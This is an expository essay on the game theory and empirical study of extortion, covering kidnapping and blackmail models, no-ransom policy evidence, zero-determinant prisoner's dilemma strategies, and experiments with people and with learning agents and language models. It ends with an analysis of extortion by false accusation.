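A kidnapper needs the family to believe that he may kill the hostage if it does not pay, and that he will release the hostage if it does. Selten built a model of this in 1976, which Iqbal and colleagues restate and extend. The kidnapper demands D, and the family offers some amount C, which may be less. If the offer falls short, he kills the hostage in anger with probability

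k(1 − C/D),

where k is the probability that he does so if the family offers nothing. He never gains by this. If he keeps his temper, he chooses whichever of release and killing is better for him. Killing gets him no ransom, costs him something even if he escapes, and brings a punishment at least as severe if the police catch him. As long as killing does not make capture less likely, he prefers to release the hostage, so a family that pays in full can expect to get the hostage back.

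The most he can demand and still receive in full is

k/(1 + k) × W/(1 − r),

where W is what the hostage's death would cost the family, expressed in money, and r is the probability that the police catch him and return the ransom. Suppose W is $1 million, k is 25% and r is 20%. His best demand is $250,000. If he asks for $312,500, the family offers half of it and accepts a 12.5% risk that he kills the hostage. If he asks for more than about $417,000, it offers nothing. A more violent reputation is worth money to him. With k at 50%, he could demand about $417,000 and receive all of it.

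In the model, the ransom goes up when the police are more likely to catch the kidnapper, because the family will pay more if it is more likely to get its money back. The kidnapper still does worse overall, since the larger ransom only offsets the chance that he loses it, and he is also more likely to go to prison.

Iqbal and colleagues let the chance of capture depend on whether the kidnapper killed the hostage. Suppose the hostage has seen his face, so the police catch him 60% of the time if he releases the hostage and 10% of the time if he kills the hostage. If he has received $250,000, and capture would cost him $1 million after a release and $1.5 million after a killing, he loses $500,000 on average by releasing the hostage. By killing he loses $240,000, even if killing costs him $100,000 when he escapes. A family that understands this has no reason to pay. The authorities can restore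 the incentive to release hostages by trying harder to catch kidnappers who kill. If the family would suffer less from a death when the killer is in prison, this extra effort also lowers the ransom slightly, although Iqbal and colleagues write in their text that the ransom would rise.

### Blackmailers who come back

Unlike a kidnapper who frees a hostage, a blackmailer keeps her leverage after being paid, because she still knows the secret. In *Money Or Reputation*, Leppämäki (2025) models a blackmailer who cannot commit to making no further demands, and finds conditions under which the victim still pays. In equilibrium, the blackmailer receives a "blackmail premium" that compensates her for keeping the secret instead of taking the money and revealing it anyway.

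Suppose Alice could sell Bob's secret to a newspaper for $500, and publication would cost him $10,000. If Bob pays her $1,000 and convinces her that she will never get another cent, she has no reason to keep quiet, so she sells the secret as well. If he instead pays her $100 a year, and she values each year's payment at 90% of the one before, her future payments are worth $900 to her. That is more than the newspaper would pay, so she keeps quiet. The prospect of more payments makes her silence credible, but it also means Bob can never finish paying.

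She may also demand more than $100 next time. By paying, Bob has shown her that he is not stubborn, and in Kreps and Wilson's model one payment destroys his reputation permanently. If she can demand $1,000 every year, his first payment may lead him to lose more than the secret was worth. He should compare the harm with the total he expects to pay, which he can't estimate well from the first demand.

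States that pay extortionists can face further demands too. War on the Rocks, an online magazine about security policy, recounts how pirates from Algiers seized American ships in the early 1790s and demanded large ransoms. When Congress sent $1 million, pirates from Tripoli demanded a payment of their own. Pirates kidnapped another 700 Americans over the next 20 years. The magazine quotes a writer who says that "no payment was ever final" with the Barbary powers, which included Algiers and Tripoli.

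### Governments that refuse to pay ransom

The modern American policy began in 1973, when members of the group Black September took diplomats hostage in Khartoum, Sudan. RAND's *Why the U.S. Swaps Prisoners but Doesn't Pay Ransom* (2014) describes how the president, answering a question from reporters, said that the government would not give in to blackmail, and his answer became general policy. The hostage-takers heard it on the news and, within hours, killed two Americans and a Belgian.

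Supporters of the policy argue that refusing removes the reason to kidnap Americans. *Why concessions should not be made to terrorist kidnappers* (Brandt, George and Sandler, 2016) provides the strongest evidence that concessions encourage kidnapping. It divides countries into three groups by how often they made concessions, and uses a statistical model of the number of kidnappings that allows the underlying rate to change at different points in time. From 2001 to 2013, terrorists' negotiating successes encouraged 64% to 87% more kidnappings, depending on the group. From 1978 to 2013, the increase was 26% to 57%.

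These figures are hard to interpret because governments do not make concessions at random. A strong terrorist group may both win more concessions and take more hostages, so the two could rise together even if neither caused the other.

Researchers at RAND, an American policy research organisation, had reached a more sceptical conclusion in the 1970s. The State Department had asked them how to negotiate for hostages, and they studied past incidents in nine countries, including Argentina, Turkey and Uruguay. They found little correlation between a government's negotiating policy and whether more kidnappings followed. Jenkins, who led the work, suggests several reasons. Kidnappers may not know about the policy or may not believe it. They often make their demands to a different government. They may also gain publicity, or protection from military attack, even if nobody meets their demands. Kidnappers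 who benefit in this way are, in Kreps and Wilson's terms, threateners who gain overall even when the target refuses, so a reputation for refusing cannot deter them.

Jenkins thinks what happens to the kidnappers matters more. Kidnappings decline where the authorities catch kidnappers, punish them severely and destroy their organisations. HSToday's *A 50-Year-Old Terrorist Innovation Is Still Creating Life-and-Death Dramas* explains how this could make refusal look more effective than it was. Kidnappings in Latin America fell as governments destroyed the groups responsible, often through brutal repression, and embassy takeovers fell as governments fortified their embassies. Governments were also becoming less willing to make concessions, and people credited that policy with the declines.

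More recent figures agree with the RAND study, but they are crude. The think tank New America's *To Pay Ransom or Not to Pay Ransom?* counts 225 American hostages since 2001, compared with 148 from Italy, 143 from France and 137 from Britain. It finds no clear link between a country's ransom policy and how many of its citizens are kidnapped, and attributes most kidnappings to instability in places such as Iraq, Syria and Yemen. The raw numbers overstate the risk to Americans, because the United States has more than four times as many people as any of the other three countries. Britain and France are easier to compare because their populations are similar. They had similar numbers of hostages, although Britain refuses to pay ransoms and France has reportedly paid them. But a fair comparison would also have to account for how many aid workers, journalists and other travellers from each country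 were in dangerous places.

Both sets of findings can be true. If kidnappers seize whichever Westerner they can find and learn the hostage's nationality later, one government's ransom encourages them to take citizens of every Western country. Concessions then increase kidnapping overall, but a government that refuses gains little protection for its own citizens.

Refusing has a clearer effect on people whom kidnappers have already taken. According to New America's *American Hostages More Likely to Remain in Captivity or Die*, jihadist groups freed eight out of ten hostages from the European Union, but only one in four Americans and one in three Britons. If we generously assume that policy alone explains this difference and that concessions raise kidnappings by 64% to 87%, then for every 100 people kidnapped under a policy of refusal, 75 would not be freed. Under a policy of concessions, 164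 to 187 people would be kidnapped, but only about 33 to 37 of them would not be freed. On this measure, refusing leads to a greater loss of life and freedom than making concessions.

The calculation leaves out what the kidnappers do with the money. New America estimates that ransoms made up no more than 4% of the income of the Islamic State (ISIS) in 2014, but a group with fewer sources of income may depend on them much more. The calculation also leaves out demands for something other than money. Jenkins notes that governments have reasons to refuse these whether or not refusing deters anyone, because releasing prisoners undermines the courts, and other political concessions let hostage-takers influence foreign policy. He believes the American government should not pay ransom, but he has worked on cases in which private parties paid. The policy never applied to families and companies, so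 a kidnapper who is certain that the government will refuse may still expect someone to pay.

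## Extortion between players with short memories

A reputation for refusing works only if threateners know how Bob answered earlier threats. When the same two players meet repeatedly, extortion is possible with much less information. In 2012 the computer scientist William Press and the physicist Freeman Dyson showed that a player who remembers only the last round can secure an unfair share of the gains without stating a demand.

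Alice and Bob play the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, they each choose whether to cooperate or defect without seeing the other's choice. They get 3 points each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0.

Press and Dyson (2012) studied memory-one strategies in *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*. These consist of four probabilities of cooperating, one for each possible outcome of the last round. The best known is tit for tat, which copies the other player's last move.

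### How four probabilities fix the shares

Call the amount by which a player's score exceeds 1, the score for mutual defection, that player's surplus. Alice wants her average surplus to be χ times Bob's. Press and Dyson call χ the extortion factor. If χ is 3, she can play as follows:

| Last round | Alice's surplus | Bob's surplus | Alice's surplus minus three times Bob's | Chance that Alice cooperates next |
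|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 2 | 2 | −4 | 11/13 |
| Only Alice cooperated | −1 | 4 | −13 | 1/2 |
| Only Bob cooperated | 4 | −1 | 7 | 7/26 |
| Both defected | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The last column is the fourth column divided by 26, plus 1 if Alice cooperated in the previous round. The fourth column raises her chance of cooperating after rounds that put her ahead of a three-to-one split, and lowers it after rounds that put her behind.

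*The Evolution of Extortion in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Games* (Hilbe, Nowak and Sigmund, 2012) gives a short proof that this enforces the split. The fourth column divided by 26 is the expected change in Alice's probability of cooperating from one round to the next. A probability cannot keep rising or falling forever, so over a long game these changes average zero. Alice's average surplus minus three times Bob's must therefore also be zero, whatever Bob does. Press and Dyson called strategies of this kind "zero-determinant" because their own proof works by making a determinant equal zero.

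Bob still controls how large the two surpluses are. If he cooperates at random with a fixed probability, the averages are:

| How often Bob cooperates | How often Alice cooperates | Alice's average score | Bob's average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 25% | 14% | 1.83 | 1.28 |
| 50% | 29% | 2.56 | 1.52 |
| 75% | 46% | 3.20 | 1.73 |
| 100% | 64% | 3.73 | 1.91 |

When Bob cooperates more, his score rises, and Alice's rises by three times as much. He does best by always cooperating, even though Alice then defects in more than a third of the rounds.

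Alice cannot raise χ indefinitely, because Bob needs some reason to cooperate. At χ = 5, she can get at most 3.94, and Bob then gets 1.59. As χ grows without limit, her best score approaches 4.33 and his falls to 1, which he could get by always defecting. At χ = 1 the split is fair, and tit for tat is one of the strategies that enforce it.

Other zero-determinant strategies let Alice set Bob's average score at any value from 1 to 3, although she can't set her own. Press found these first, when a program he had written kept crashing. He had assumed that a player's strategy always affects his own score. In his replies to questions on the website Edge (2012), he suggests that two players who both know about these strategies could make an enforceable treaty. Each would hold the other's score at 3 and lower it for a while if the other cheated.

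### An extorter who makes no threat

In this kind of extortion, Bob can only infer Alice's terms from her moves, which look much like those of an ordinary player who cooperates most readily with people who cooperate. Unlike in the threats discussed so far, Alice announces nothing and sets no deadline, and Bob never has to choose between giving in and suffering a particular harm.

Alice's threat is also more credible here. Pressing the button cost her $500 and gained her nothing once Bob had refused, whereas defecting gains her points in the same round, so Bob has little reason to doubt that she will do it. Giving in also gets Bob 1.91 points, compared with 1 if neither of them ever cooperated, while paying the $1,000 left him worse off than if Alice had left him alone. Alice is therefore offering him a gain, though a poor one, and her terms are extortionate only in comparison with a fair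 split. These results are better evidence about unfair bargains in lasting relationships than about how to respond to a one-off threat.

### Why a longer memory does not help

Press and Dyson prove that if Alice's strategy uses only the last round, Bob gains no advantage by keeping a longer record of her play. For every strategy of his that looks further back, some memory-one strategy would give each player the same average score as it does.

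Suppose that after a round in which he and Alice both cooperated, Bob checks the round before it. He cooperates 90% of the time if Alice cooperated in that earlier round, and 50% of the time if she didn't. Alice's next move depends only on the last round, so she cannot respond to the distinction he is making. If she had cooperated in the earlier round in three quarters of those cases, he would do exactly as well by ignoring it and cooperating 80% of the time. Changing his strategy quickly doesn't help him either, for a similar reason. The economist Drew Fudenberg told Press and Dyson that this is not very surprising, because the only reason to let the past affect your play is that your opponent lets it affect theirs.

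A long memory may still be useful despite the theorem, which assumes that Alice's strategy is fixed. If she might change her terms when she sees signs that Bob is refusing them, her play depends on more than the last round. The theorem also establishes only that an equally good short-memory strategy exists. Bob may need a long record to work out whom he is playing and which strategy to use.

It also covers only the match between these two players. *A Predictive Strategy for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2020) points out that an extorter has no control over matches she is not in, which matters when players compete for the highest total against many opponents. In *Evolution reinforces cooperation with the emergence of self-recognition mechanisms* (2018), Knight, Harper and colleagues simulated evolution with 164 strategies and found that sophisticated players with long memories outperformed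 many that do well in two-player games.

### Adapting or holding out

How Bob fares depends on whether he thinks about Alice at all. Suppose he only makes small changes to his own strategy and keeps those that raise his score. Press and Dyson simulated such a player against an extorter with χ = 5, and in every run he ended up giving her the highest score she could get. They did not prove that this always happens, but they concluded that Alice could set her strategy and leave it unchanged.

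Alternatively, Bob can consider that Alice has a strategy and might change it. He can then refuse her terms, as a responder in the ultimatum game can, in the hope that she will offer better ones. At χ = 3, always defecting lowers his score by 0.91 points per round compared with giving in, and hers by 2.73. If she responds by cooperating fully, he gains 1.09 points per round compared with giving in, so six rounds of resistance are worthwhile if they lead to more than five rounds of full cooperation. Resistance gains him nothing if Alice never changes her strategy.

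Bob doesn't have to defect all the time to put pressure on Alice. *Outlearning extortioners* (Chen and Fu, 2023) describes "unbending" strategies, against which an extorter gets the highest score by offering a fair split. Some of these strategies are generous. In one, Bob always cooperates after Alice cooperates. After she defects, he cooperates with probability 2/11 if he cooperated in that round and 4/11 if he defected too. This zero-determinant strategy makes his shortfall from 3 points three times hers.

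When both players enforce a ratio, the two ratios together determine the scores. If Alice keeps χ at 3, she averages 2.50 and Bob 1.50. At χ = 2 she averages 2.60 and he averages 1.80, and at χ = 1 both get 3. A higher χ now lowers her score, so if she adjusts χ to earn more, she will end up at the fair value, χ = 1.

While he waits, Bob gets 1.50 instead of the 1.91 he could get by giving in. He also needs Alice to adapt. If neither player will change strategy, neither gets what they wanted, and if both know that the more flexible player gives way, each has a reason to commit first. An unbending strategy may also fail to produce cooperation when cooperating creates little value. In *Steering control of payoff-maximizing players in adaptive learning dynamics*, Chen and Fu (2023) consider opponents who respond only to the other player's last move. Against one class of unbending strategies,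 such an opponent can always do best by reliably returning cooperation, provided that cooperating gives the other player at least 1.62 times what the cooperator gives up. Below that ratio, never cooperating is sometimes better.

### What happens in populations

Press and Dyson called a target who adjusts his play to raise his score an "evolutionary" player. Karl Sigmund and Martin Nowak, who study the evolution of cooperation, objected on Edge that such a player adapts but does not evolve, because evolution takes place in a population. If Alice's success leads others to copy her, she will meet more and more extorters, and when two extorters each insist on three times the other's surplus, both get a surplus of zero.

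Hilbe, Nowak and Sigmund simulated populations in which players copy those who score well and occasionally try something new. In their game, cooperating lowers a player's score by a fixed amount and raises the partner's by more. When players could choose among five strategies, including extortion, extorters were never the most common type, but they helped cooperation get started. Among players who always defect, an extorter scores the same as everyone else, so extorters can spread by chance. Once they have replaced most of the defectors, a strategy called win-stay, lose-shift can take over. This strategy cooperates if both players made the same move in the last round. In a direct contest it outscores extorters whenever the population is larger than 1 + χ, which at χ = 3 means five or more players.

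Extortion does better in very small populations, because lowering a rival's payoff there can help a player as much as raising its own. When Hilbe and colleagues allowed players to use any memory-one strategy, extorters did well only in populations of about ten or fewer.

Extortion can also last when the two sides come from separate populations, such as animals and the microbes that live in them, because extorters never meet each other. They must still resist the temptation to always defect against partners who have learned to cooperate. In the simulations, the side that evolved more slowly could become the extorter, and in one case it took more than 90% of the surplus. Its slowness worked like a commitment because the faster side adapted before the slower side could respond.

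In a single population, generosity does much better. Stewart and Plotkin (2013), in *From extortion to generosity, evolution in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, studied generous strategies that, like Bob's above, never score more than their opponents. Populations of 100 that began with extorters evolved towards generosity. When any memory-one strategy could appear, populations spent more than 100 times as long near the most durable generous strategies as they would have by chance. But a player can be too generous. In a population of 100, a generous strategy of this kind can hold off every rival only if a rival who departs from mutual cooperation loses at least 51% as much as the generous player does.

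*Evolutionary instability of Zero Determinant strategies demonstrates that winning isn't everything* (2012) also found that extortionate strategies evolve into less coercive ones. Extorters might avoid this by recognising each other and extorting only outsiders. Knight and colleagues found that strategies trained to resist invasion sometimes developed "handshakes", sequences of moves they used to identify copies of themselves.

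### Experiments with people

People do not behave like the target who only adapts. In *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner's dilemma* (Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski, 2014), 60 students at two German universities each played 60 rounds against a computer program. The students did not know how long the game would last or that they were playing a program. The program used one of four zero-determinant strategies, two extortionate and two generous. The stronger extorter had χ = 3, like Alice, but reacted twice as sharply, so it never cooperated after a round in which it alone had cooperated.

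A student could earn the most against any of the four programs by always cooperating. But students cooperated in only 34.2% of rounds against the extorters, compared with 67.7% against the generous programs. The extorters earned more than their opponents, but the generous programs earned over 18% more than the extorters. In the last ten rounds, a third of the students facing an extorter never cooperated, versus only one of the 30 facing a generous program.

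Refusing to cooperate punished the program but also lowered the students' own earnings. Against the stronger extorter, each drop of ten percentage points in a student's cooperation cost the program about 2.9 cents per round and the student 1.1 cents. Cooperation paid about equally well against the generous programs, and there students learned to cooperate more as the game went on. This makes it less likely that the students facing extorters just failed to discover that cooperating paid. More than half said afterwards that a concern for equality had influenced them. *Evolutionary instability of selfish learning in repeated games* reanalyses data from an experiment of this kind and also expresses doubt that selfish learning can fully explain how people adapt.

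In *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2016) tested both explanations with 256 students. They used the stronger extorter and the stronger generous program, varied the game's length between 60 and 500 rounds, and told only some students that they were playing a computer. When students knew this and played 500 rounds, the extorter averaged 2.94 points and the generous program 2.26. Students cooperated about equally with both, in 68% and 65% of rounds. In the last 60 rounds the extorter averaged 3.13, more than it could have got from mutual cooperation but still well below its maximum of 3.73.

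The extortionate program did better than the generous one only when students knew they were playing a machine and had a long game in which to learn. In 60-round games with students who knew, the two programs did about equally well. When students did not know, the generous program won at both lengths, and by more in the longer game. These results fit Press and Dyson's argument, since punishing an opponent makes more sense if the opponent might respond. But people may also mind unfairness less when it comes from a machine, and the experiment does not separate the two explanations.

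Human extorters also do better when their position is strong. In *Asymmetric Power Boosts Extortion in an Economic Experiment*, one player in each group had more power than the others. Thirteen of the 29 powerful players cooperated less than their partners. These extorters earned 27.1 cents and their partners earned 16.1, while the other 16 powerful players earned 22.1. D'Arcangelo, Andreozzi and Faillo (2021), in *Human players manage to extort more than the mutual cooperation payoff*, found that people try to extort each other but succeed only in games where extortion can be part of a Nash equilibrium. In other games, their attempts made cooperation break down.

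Punishment may not stop extortion if the extorter has an extra incentive to come out ahead. In *Extortion strategies resist disciplining when higher competitiveness is rewarded with extra gain*, some players could earn a €10 bonus by being more competitive. Their partners often defected in protest, but the extorters did not become more cooperative. They earned less from the game itself than generous players did, and came out ahead only because of the bonus.

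### Learning programs and language models

Programs that learn during a game can be exploited in the same way as Press and Dyson's adapting target. In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) trained an agent against many randomly chosen memory-one strategies, so that it learned to work out its opponent's strategy during a 100-round game and adjust to it. They then stopped training this agent and trained a second agent against it. The second agent learned to extort the first by exploiting its readiness to adjust.

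When Weis and colleagues trained two such extorters against each other, both became more cooperative. Each was still adjusting to its opponent, so each could push the other towards cooperation. In earlier theory, two extorters left each other with nothing, but their strategies were fixed. Cooperation also emerged when agents played half their games against other learning agents and half against random memory-one strategies. If the agents played only each other, or knew in advance whom they were facing, they ended up defecting.

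In *SODE*, Jung, Oh and colleagues (2026) had five small language models play 30-round games against the four programs from the German experiment. Three were reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before answering, and two were ordinary models trained to follow instructions. On average, the reasoning models cooperated 29 percentage points more with generous opponents than with extorters, and their games against extorters often ended in mutual defection. The ordinary models treated both kinds of opponent almost the same, and one of them, Llama, became more likely to cooperate after its opponent had taken advantage of it.

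The reasoning models may have defected for a different reason than the students, who were punishing their opponents. In the examples that Jung and colleagues print, the model Qwen estimates how likely its opponent is to cooperate, calculates its expected score for one round, and defects because that always scores higher in a single round. Its calculation leaves out how its choice might affect later rounds. When Jung and colleagues added a reminder that maximising the immediate payoff may not give the highest total, Qwen cooperated more consistently with generous opponents. Its cooperation with extorters still collapsed, and the gap between its cooperation with the two groups grew from 53 to 80 points.

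The prompt also stated exactly how many rounds the models would play, which the German students did not know. A model that expected its opponent to reason by backward induction would have had a reason to defect from the start. Larger models may be better at recognising an opponent's strategy. Singh (2025), in *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models*, found that language models noticed within a few rounds when an opponent changed strategy. A target who is holding out needs this ability to notice when the extorter starts to offer fairer terms.

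## Social norms, anger and the shared benefit of refusing

A player who refuses an extorter in a long game may get better terms later. But when extorters choose among many people whom they cannot tell apart, most of the benefit of refusing goes to other people. Refusing is then a public good, meaning that everyone in the group benefits from it, including those who did not refuse.

Suppose Bob is one of 100 shopkeepers, each of whom receives a threat this year. The demand is $1,000, the harm is $1,500, and the threateners always follow through. Every payment attracts one more threat next year, against a shopkeeper chosen at random, while a refusal attracts none. Next year is the last, so anyone who receives a threat then will pay. Bob's average losses over the two years are:

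| | The other 99 pay | The other 99 refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Bob pays | $2,000 | $1,010 |
| Bob refuses | $2,490 | $1,500 |

Bob saves $490 by paying, whatever the others do. But each shopkeeper loses $2,000 if everyone pays and only $1,500 if everyone refuses. Bob's refusal costs him $500 and saves the group $1,000, but his share of that saving is $10. Refusing would benefit him only if he expected to be the target of more than half the threats he prevented.

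Not everyone has to refuse. If carrying out a threat costs $500, as it does for Alice, threateners lose money once more than two thirds of the shopkeepers refuse. The refusers then also protect the shopkeepers who would pay, as long as threateners cannot tell the two groups apart.

### A rule in place of a calculation

A social norm can get people to refuse. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Psychology of Normative Cognition* describes norms as a group's rules about what is appropriate, allowed, required or forbidden, enforced by social pressure and sanctions. A norm against paying also saves Bob a lot of thinking, because he only has to recognise that a demand is extortion instead of weighing each threat against the payment demanded.

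In *Learning To Be Thoughtless*, Epstein (1999) built a computer model of how norms replace thought. It has 190 agents in a ring, each following one of two conventions, such as driving on the left or on the right. An agent looks at a certain number of neighbours on each side and does what most of them do. If looking one place further would noticeably change the proportions it sees, it looks further next time. If looking less far would make no difference, it looks less far.

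When all the agents began with the same convention, they soon checked only their nearest neighbours, although some had at first checked up to 50 on each side. When they began with random conventions, the ring split into blocks. Agents inside a block stopped checking, while those at the borders between blocks continued. Epstein then made every agent behave randomly for ten periods. New blocks formed, and agents followed their new conventions with as little thought as the old ones.

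Following a custom saves thought whether the custom is to refuse or to pay. Epstein's conventions sustain themselves, since a driver surrounded by people who keep left does best to keep left. A norm of refusal needs something else to sustain it, because a shopkeeper surrounded by people who refuse does best to pay.

### Making refusal worthwhile

If Bob's neighbours would think less of him for paying, and he would lose more than $490 worth of goodwill or business as a result, their disapproval is enough to make refusing the better choice. This works only if they find out that he paid, and he has good reason to pay in secret.

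The neighbours can also help those who refuse. A commenter on *Blackmail, continued*, an online post about threats against groups, suggests a mutual fund. Suppose the shopkeepers give $500 to everyone who refuses and divide the bill equally. If they all refuse, each puts in $500 and gets $500 back, so each still loses $1,500. But if Bob alone pays the threatener, he also owes $495 to the fund and gets nothing from it, so he loses $1,505. Paying would have saved him $490 without the fund, but now leaves him $5 worse off than refusing. Another commenter would spend the money on whoever can refuse most cheaply, which makes sense if only two thirds of the group need to refuse.

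A third method is to punish the threatener. *The Use and Misuse of Coordinated Punishments* (Barron and Guo, 2019) mentions guilds and industry associations that encourage fair dealing by threatening boycotts. If each threat costs Alice $250 in lost trade, she needs half of her targets to pay, instead of a third. If it costs her more than $1,000, she loses money even if they all pay.

All three methods have drawbacks of their own. A customer who boycotts Alice gives up a bargain but shares the benefit with everyone else, so the original problem recurs on a smaller scale.

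### Anger and pride

Some people refuse without support from their neighbours, because the demand makes them angry. Reed and DeScioli (2017), in *The Emotional Moves of a Rational Actor*, trace to Schelling the idea that such anger could be useful. The economist Robert Frank later argued that natural selection shaped passions such as love, jealousy and rage to work as commitments, and Jack Hirshleifer proposed something similar in *On the Emotions as Guarantors of Threats and Promises*. An angry target does not have to work out whether refusing will deter anyone. Schwarz's proposal to give an agent a sense of pride relies on the same effect.

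Dufwenberg, Li and Smith (2025), in *Credible Threats*, studied anger with 294 participants in a game much like the ultimatum game. The first player could share $20 on terms that favoured the second, or grab $10 more for herself. If she grabbed, the second player could accept what was left or reject it, in which case both got nothing. When accepting would have left them $1, second players rejected 30 of 46 grabs (65%). When it would have left them $5, they rejected 11 of 132 (8%). Participants changed partners every round, so a second player who rejected a grab gained little from any lesson it taught.

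In the theory that Dufwenberg and colleagues were testing, anger depends on disappointment. Suppose sharing would give the second player $13, and a grab leaves him $3 and the first player $17. If he expected her to share, he is now $10 short. He values accepting at

3 − θ × 10 × 17,

where θ measures how much he wants to hurt someone who has disappointed him. Rejecting is worth nothing to him, so he rejects if θ is above about 0.018. But if he expected her to grab, he is not disappointed, and he takes the $3 however large θ is.

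In this theory, sending a threat can make it credible. A player who has threatened to reject a grab and thinks his partner believed him expects her to share, and will be angrier if she doesn't. When second players could send a message first, more than half of the messages contained threats. In the basic version of the game, first players shared 66% of the time after a threat and 46% after other messages. When they grabbed instead, second players rejected 43% of the time after making a threat and 18% after sending another message.

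The second comparison is less convincing than the first. Players chose whether to threaten, and those who already meant to reject may have threatened more often. Dufwenberg and colleagues found that the difference remained after they controlled for individual players. However, the overall rejection rate was 30% whether or not players could send messages. They suggest that this rate is misleading because successful threats prevented grabs that players would have rejected.

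Looking angry can help too. Reed and DeScioli describe an ultimatum game over $1 in which the responder, who was really an actress, first sent a written demand and a short video of her face. When she demanded 70% of the money, proposers offered more if she looked angry than if she looked neutral. When she demanded 50%, her expression made no difference, presumably because people already believed she would reject less than half.

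Anger is an unreliable defence against extortion, though. Because it depends on surprise, it may not protect people who expect to be robbed, such as the victims of a protection racket that collects every month. It also weakens quickly as refusing becomes more expensive. Most players would give up $1 to punish a grab, but few would give up $5, and refusing Alice's original threat would cost Bob $9,000. Failed threats could also leave both players with nothing, as happened in 59 of the 401 basic games in which the second player made a threat.

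Emotions can also arise in situations where they don't help. Reed and DeScioli note that people feel disgust at a dead cockroach even when they know it has been sterilised. Similarly, Bob's anger may make him refuse even when nobody will ever hear of it. Someone who wants him to suffer the threatened harm could provoke him into refusing by making the demand as insulting as possible. The person making an unfair demand can also use anger to support it, as the actress did. If Alice and Bob are both too angry to back down, they are in the same position as two drivers who have thrown out their steering wheels.

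### An experiment with ransomware

Chen, Wang and Lang, in *Coping with Digital Extortion*, tested whether reminding people of a norm makes them refuse to pay. They put online participants in groups of one attacker and two defenders for 30 rounds. Each defender had data worth 100 points and could spend 30 on security, which reduced an attack's chance of success from 80% to 30%. The attacker saw who had invested, then either attacked one defender and named a ransom or stayed out and collected 40 points. After a successful attack, the defender had to pay the ransom or lose the data.

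By backward induction, a defender will pay any ransom up to 100. An attack is then worth an average of 80 points against an unprotected defender and 30 against a protected one, so both defenders should invest and the attacker should stay out.

In some groups, the defenders saw one of four messages when they had to decide. Two messages said what they should do, which was either to invest or to refuse to pay so as to discourage future attacks. The other two reported that defenders in an earlier session had invested 73% of the time, or had refused to pay 62% of the time. The average results were:

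| Message | Defenders invested | Defenders paid after a successful attack | Attacker attacked | Ransom demanded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 50% | 50% | 66 |
| You should invest | 73%* | 59% | 41% | 59* |
| You should not pay | 42% | 32%* | 39% | 53* |
| Others invested 73% of the time | 61% | 58% | 42% | 64 |
| Others refused 62% of the time | 54% | 47% | 42% | 58* |

An asterisk marks a statistically significant difference from the groups that saw no message. Telling defenders what they should do changed the behaviour the message targeted, but information about what others had done had no clear effect on either decision.

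The payment figures may understate the messages' effect, because attackers responded by asking for less, and a smaller ransom is more tempting to pay. Defenders' choices were also very noisy. To separate these influences, Chen and colleagues fitted a quantal response model that also allowed for a dislike of unfair splits and a habit of repeating past investment decisions. They estimated that "you should not pay" added 56 points to the value of refusing and the message about the 62% added 23.

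By these estimates, if the ransom had stayed the same, "you should not pay" would have reduced a defender's chance of paying from 50% to about 25%. The lower ransoms would then have raised that chance to about 34%, close to the 32% that Chen and colleagues observed. The estimates depend on the model, which assumes that all defenders are equally prone to error.

None of the messages clearly reduced attacks. This is weak evidence against deterrence, because attackers do not seem to have been guided by earnings even without a message. In the groups without a message, attacking an unprotected defender earned roughly 26 points, judging by the average ransom and payment rate. Attackers would have earned 40 by staying out, yet they attacked in half of the rounds.

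Chen and colleagues also tried a 15-point penalty for paying. It lowered ransoms, which benefits defenders, but did not clearly change how often they paid. Letting the two defenders chat did not reduce payments either, perhaps because only 4% of their messages mentioned ransoms.

### Punishing one refuser as an example

A norm that only a few people follow can make them worse off. *Blackmail, continued* gives the example of plea bargaining in the United States. Prosecutors pile up charges so that the accused will plead guilty to a lesser one. To keep the threat of a harsh sentence believable, they occasionally have to put someone who refuses on trial and seek an enormous sentence. A defendant who announces that he will never bargain makes himself more likely to be that person.

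Suppose Bob is known to refuse, and 99 other people pay Alice but are watching what happens to him. Threatening him and pressing the button costs her $500. If she left him alone and even one of the others stopped paying as a result, she would lose at least $1,000. She therefore has a reason to threaten him even if she predicts his refusal perfectly, because she wants to keep the others paying. The post concludes that even an agent that follows updateless decision theory must sometimes give in.

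Bob might escape if Alice could tell him apart from the others. But as *Blackmail, continued* and its commenters point out, the others would also have to know that she could. Otherwise they would see her spare him and conclude that she would spare them. One commenter adds that prosecutors may follow a fixed routine that ignores what kind of person they are threatening. The routine persists despite a few refusers because it usually works.

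If enough defendants refused plea bargains together, they could overwhelm the courts. A commenter who had seen estimates that over 90% of cases end in plea bargains doubted that the system could cope without them. But each defendant, like each shopkeeper, would still do better to give in while the others held out.

Refusing is safer when the threatener has no other targets to intimidate. A doctor in Finland commented that patients' relatives often threaten complaints or bad press unless a fairly healthy grandfather goes straight to a nursing home. The doctor had always refused, and had suffered nothing worse than some badmouthing. A family that needs to place only one relative gains little from punishing the doctor to discourage others from refusing.

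### Extortion by false report

A community that punishes extorters usually has to rely on reports of what they did, and this creates a new way to extort people. If a boycott would cost an honest trader $1,000, someone could demand $900 from him by threatening to falsely accuse him of extortion.

Barron and Guo show how much damage this can do. In their model, an employer hires workers one at a time. Each worker decides how hard to work, the employer decides what to pay, and nobody else sees what happened. The worker then sends a message that all later workers can read.

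Suppose good work costs a worker $500 in effort and is worth $1,000 to the employer. If workers report honestly and refuse to work for anyone who has cheated, an employer who values the next worker at least half as much as the present one will pay the $500, because she would lose all the later workers' efforts if she cheated.

Suppose a worker does nothing and threatens to accuse the employer of cheating unless she pays him $499. She was willing to pay $500 to avoid the same accusation from a worker who had earned the money, so she pays. He ends up with $499, whereas a worker who made the effort would only break even. Every worker can do this, so none of them works. The employer then has no future work to lose, so accusations no longer hurt her and she pays nothing. Barron and Guo prove that this is the only possible outcome in their model. Letting the employer publicly answer the accusation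 does not help, because she would claim extortion whether or not it had happened.

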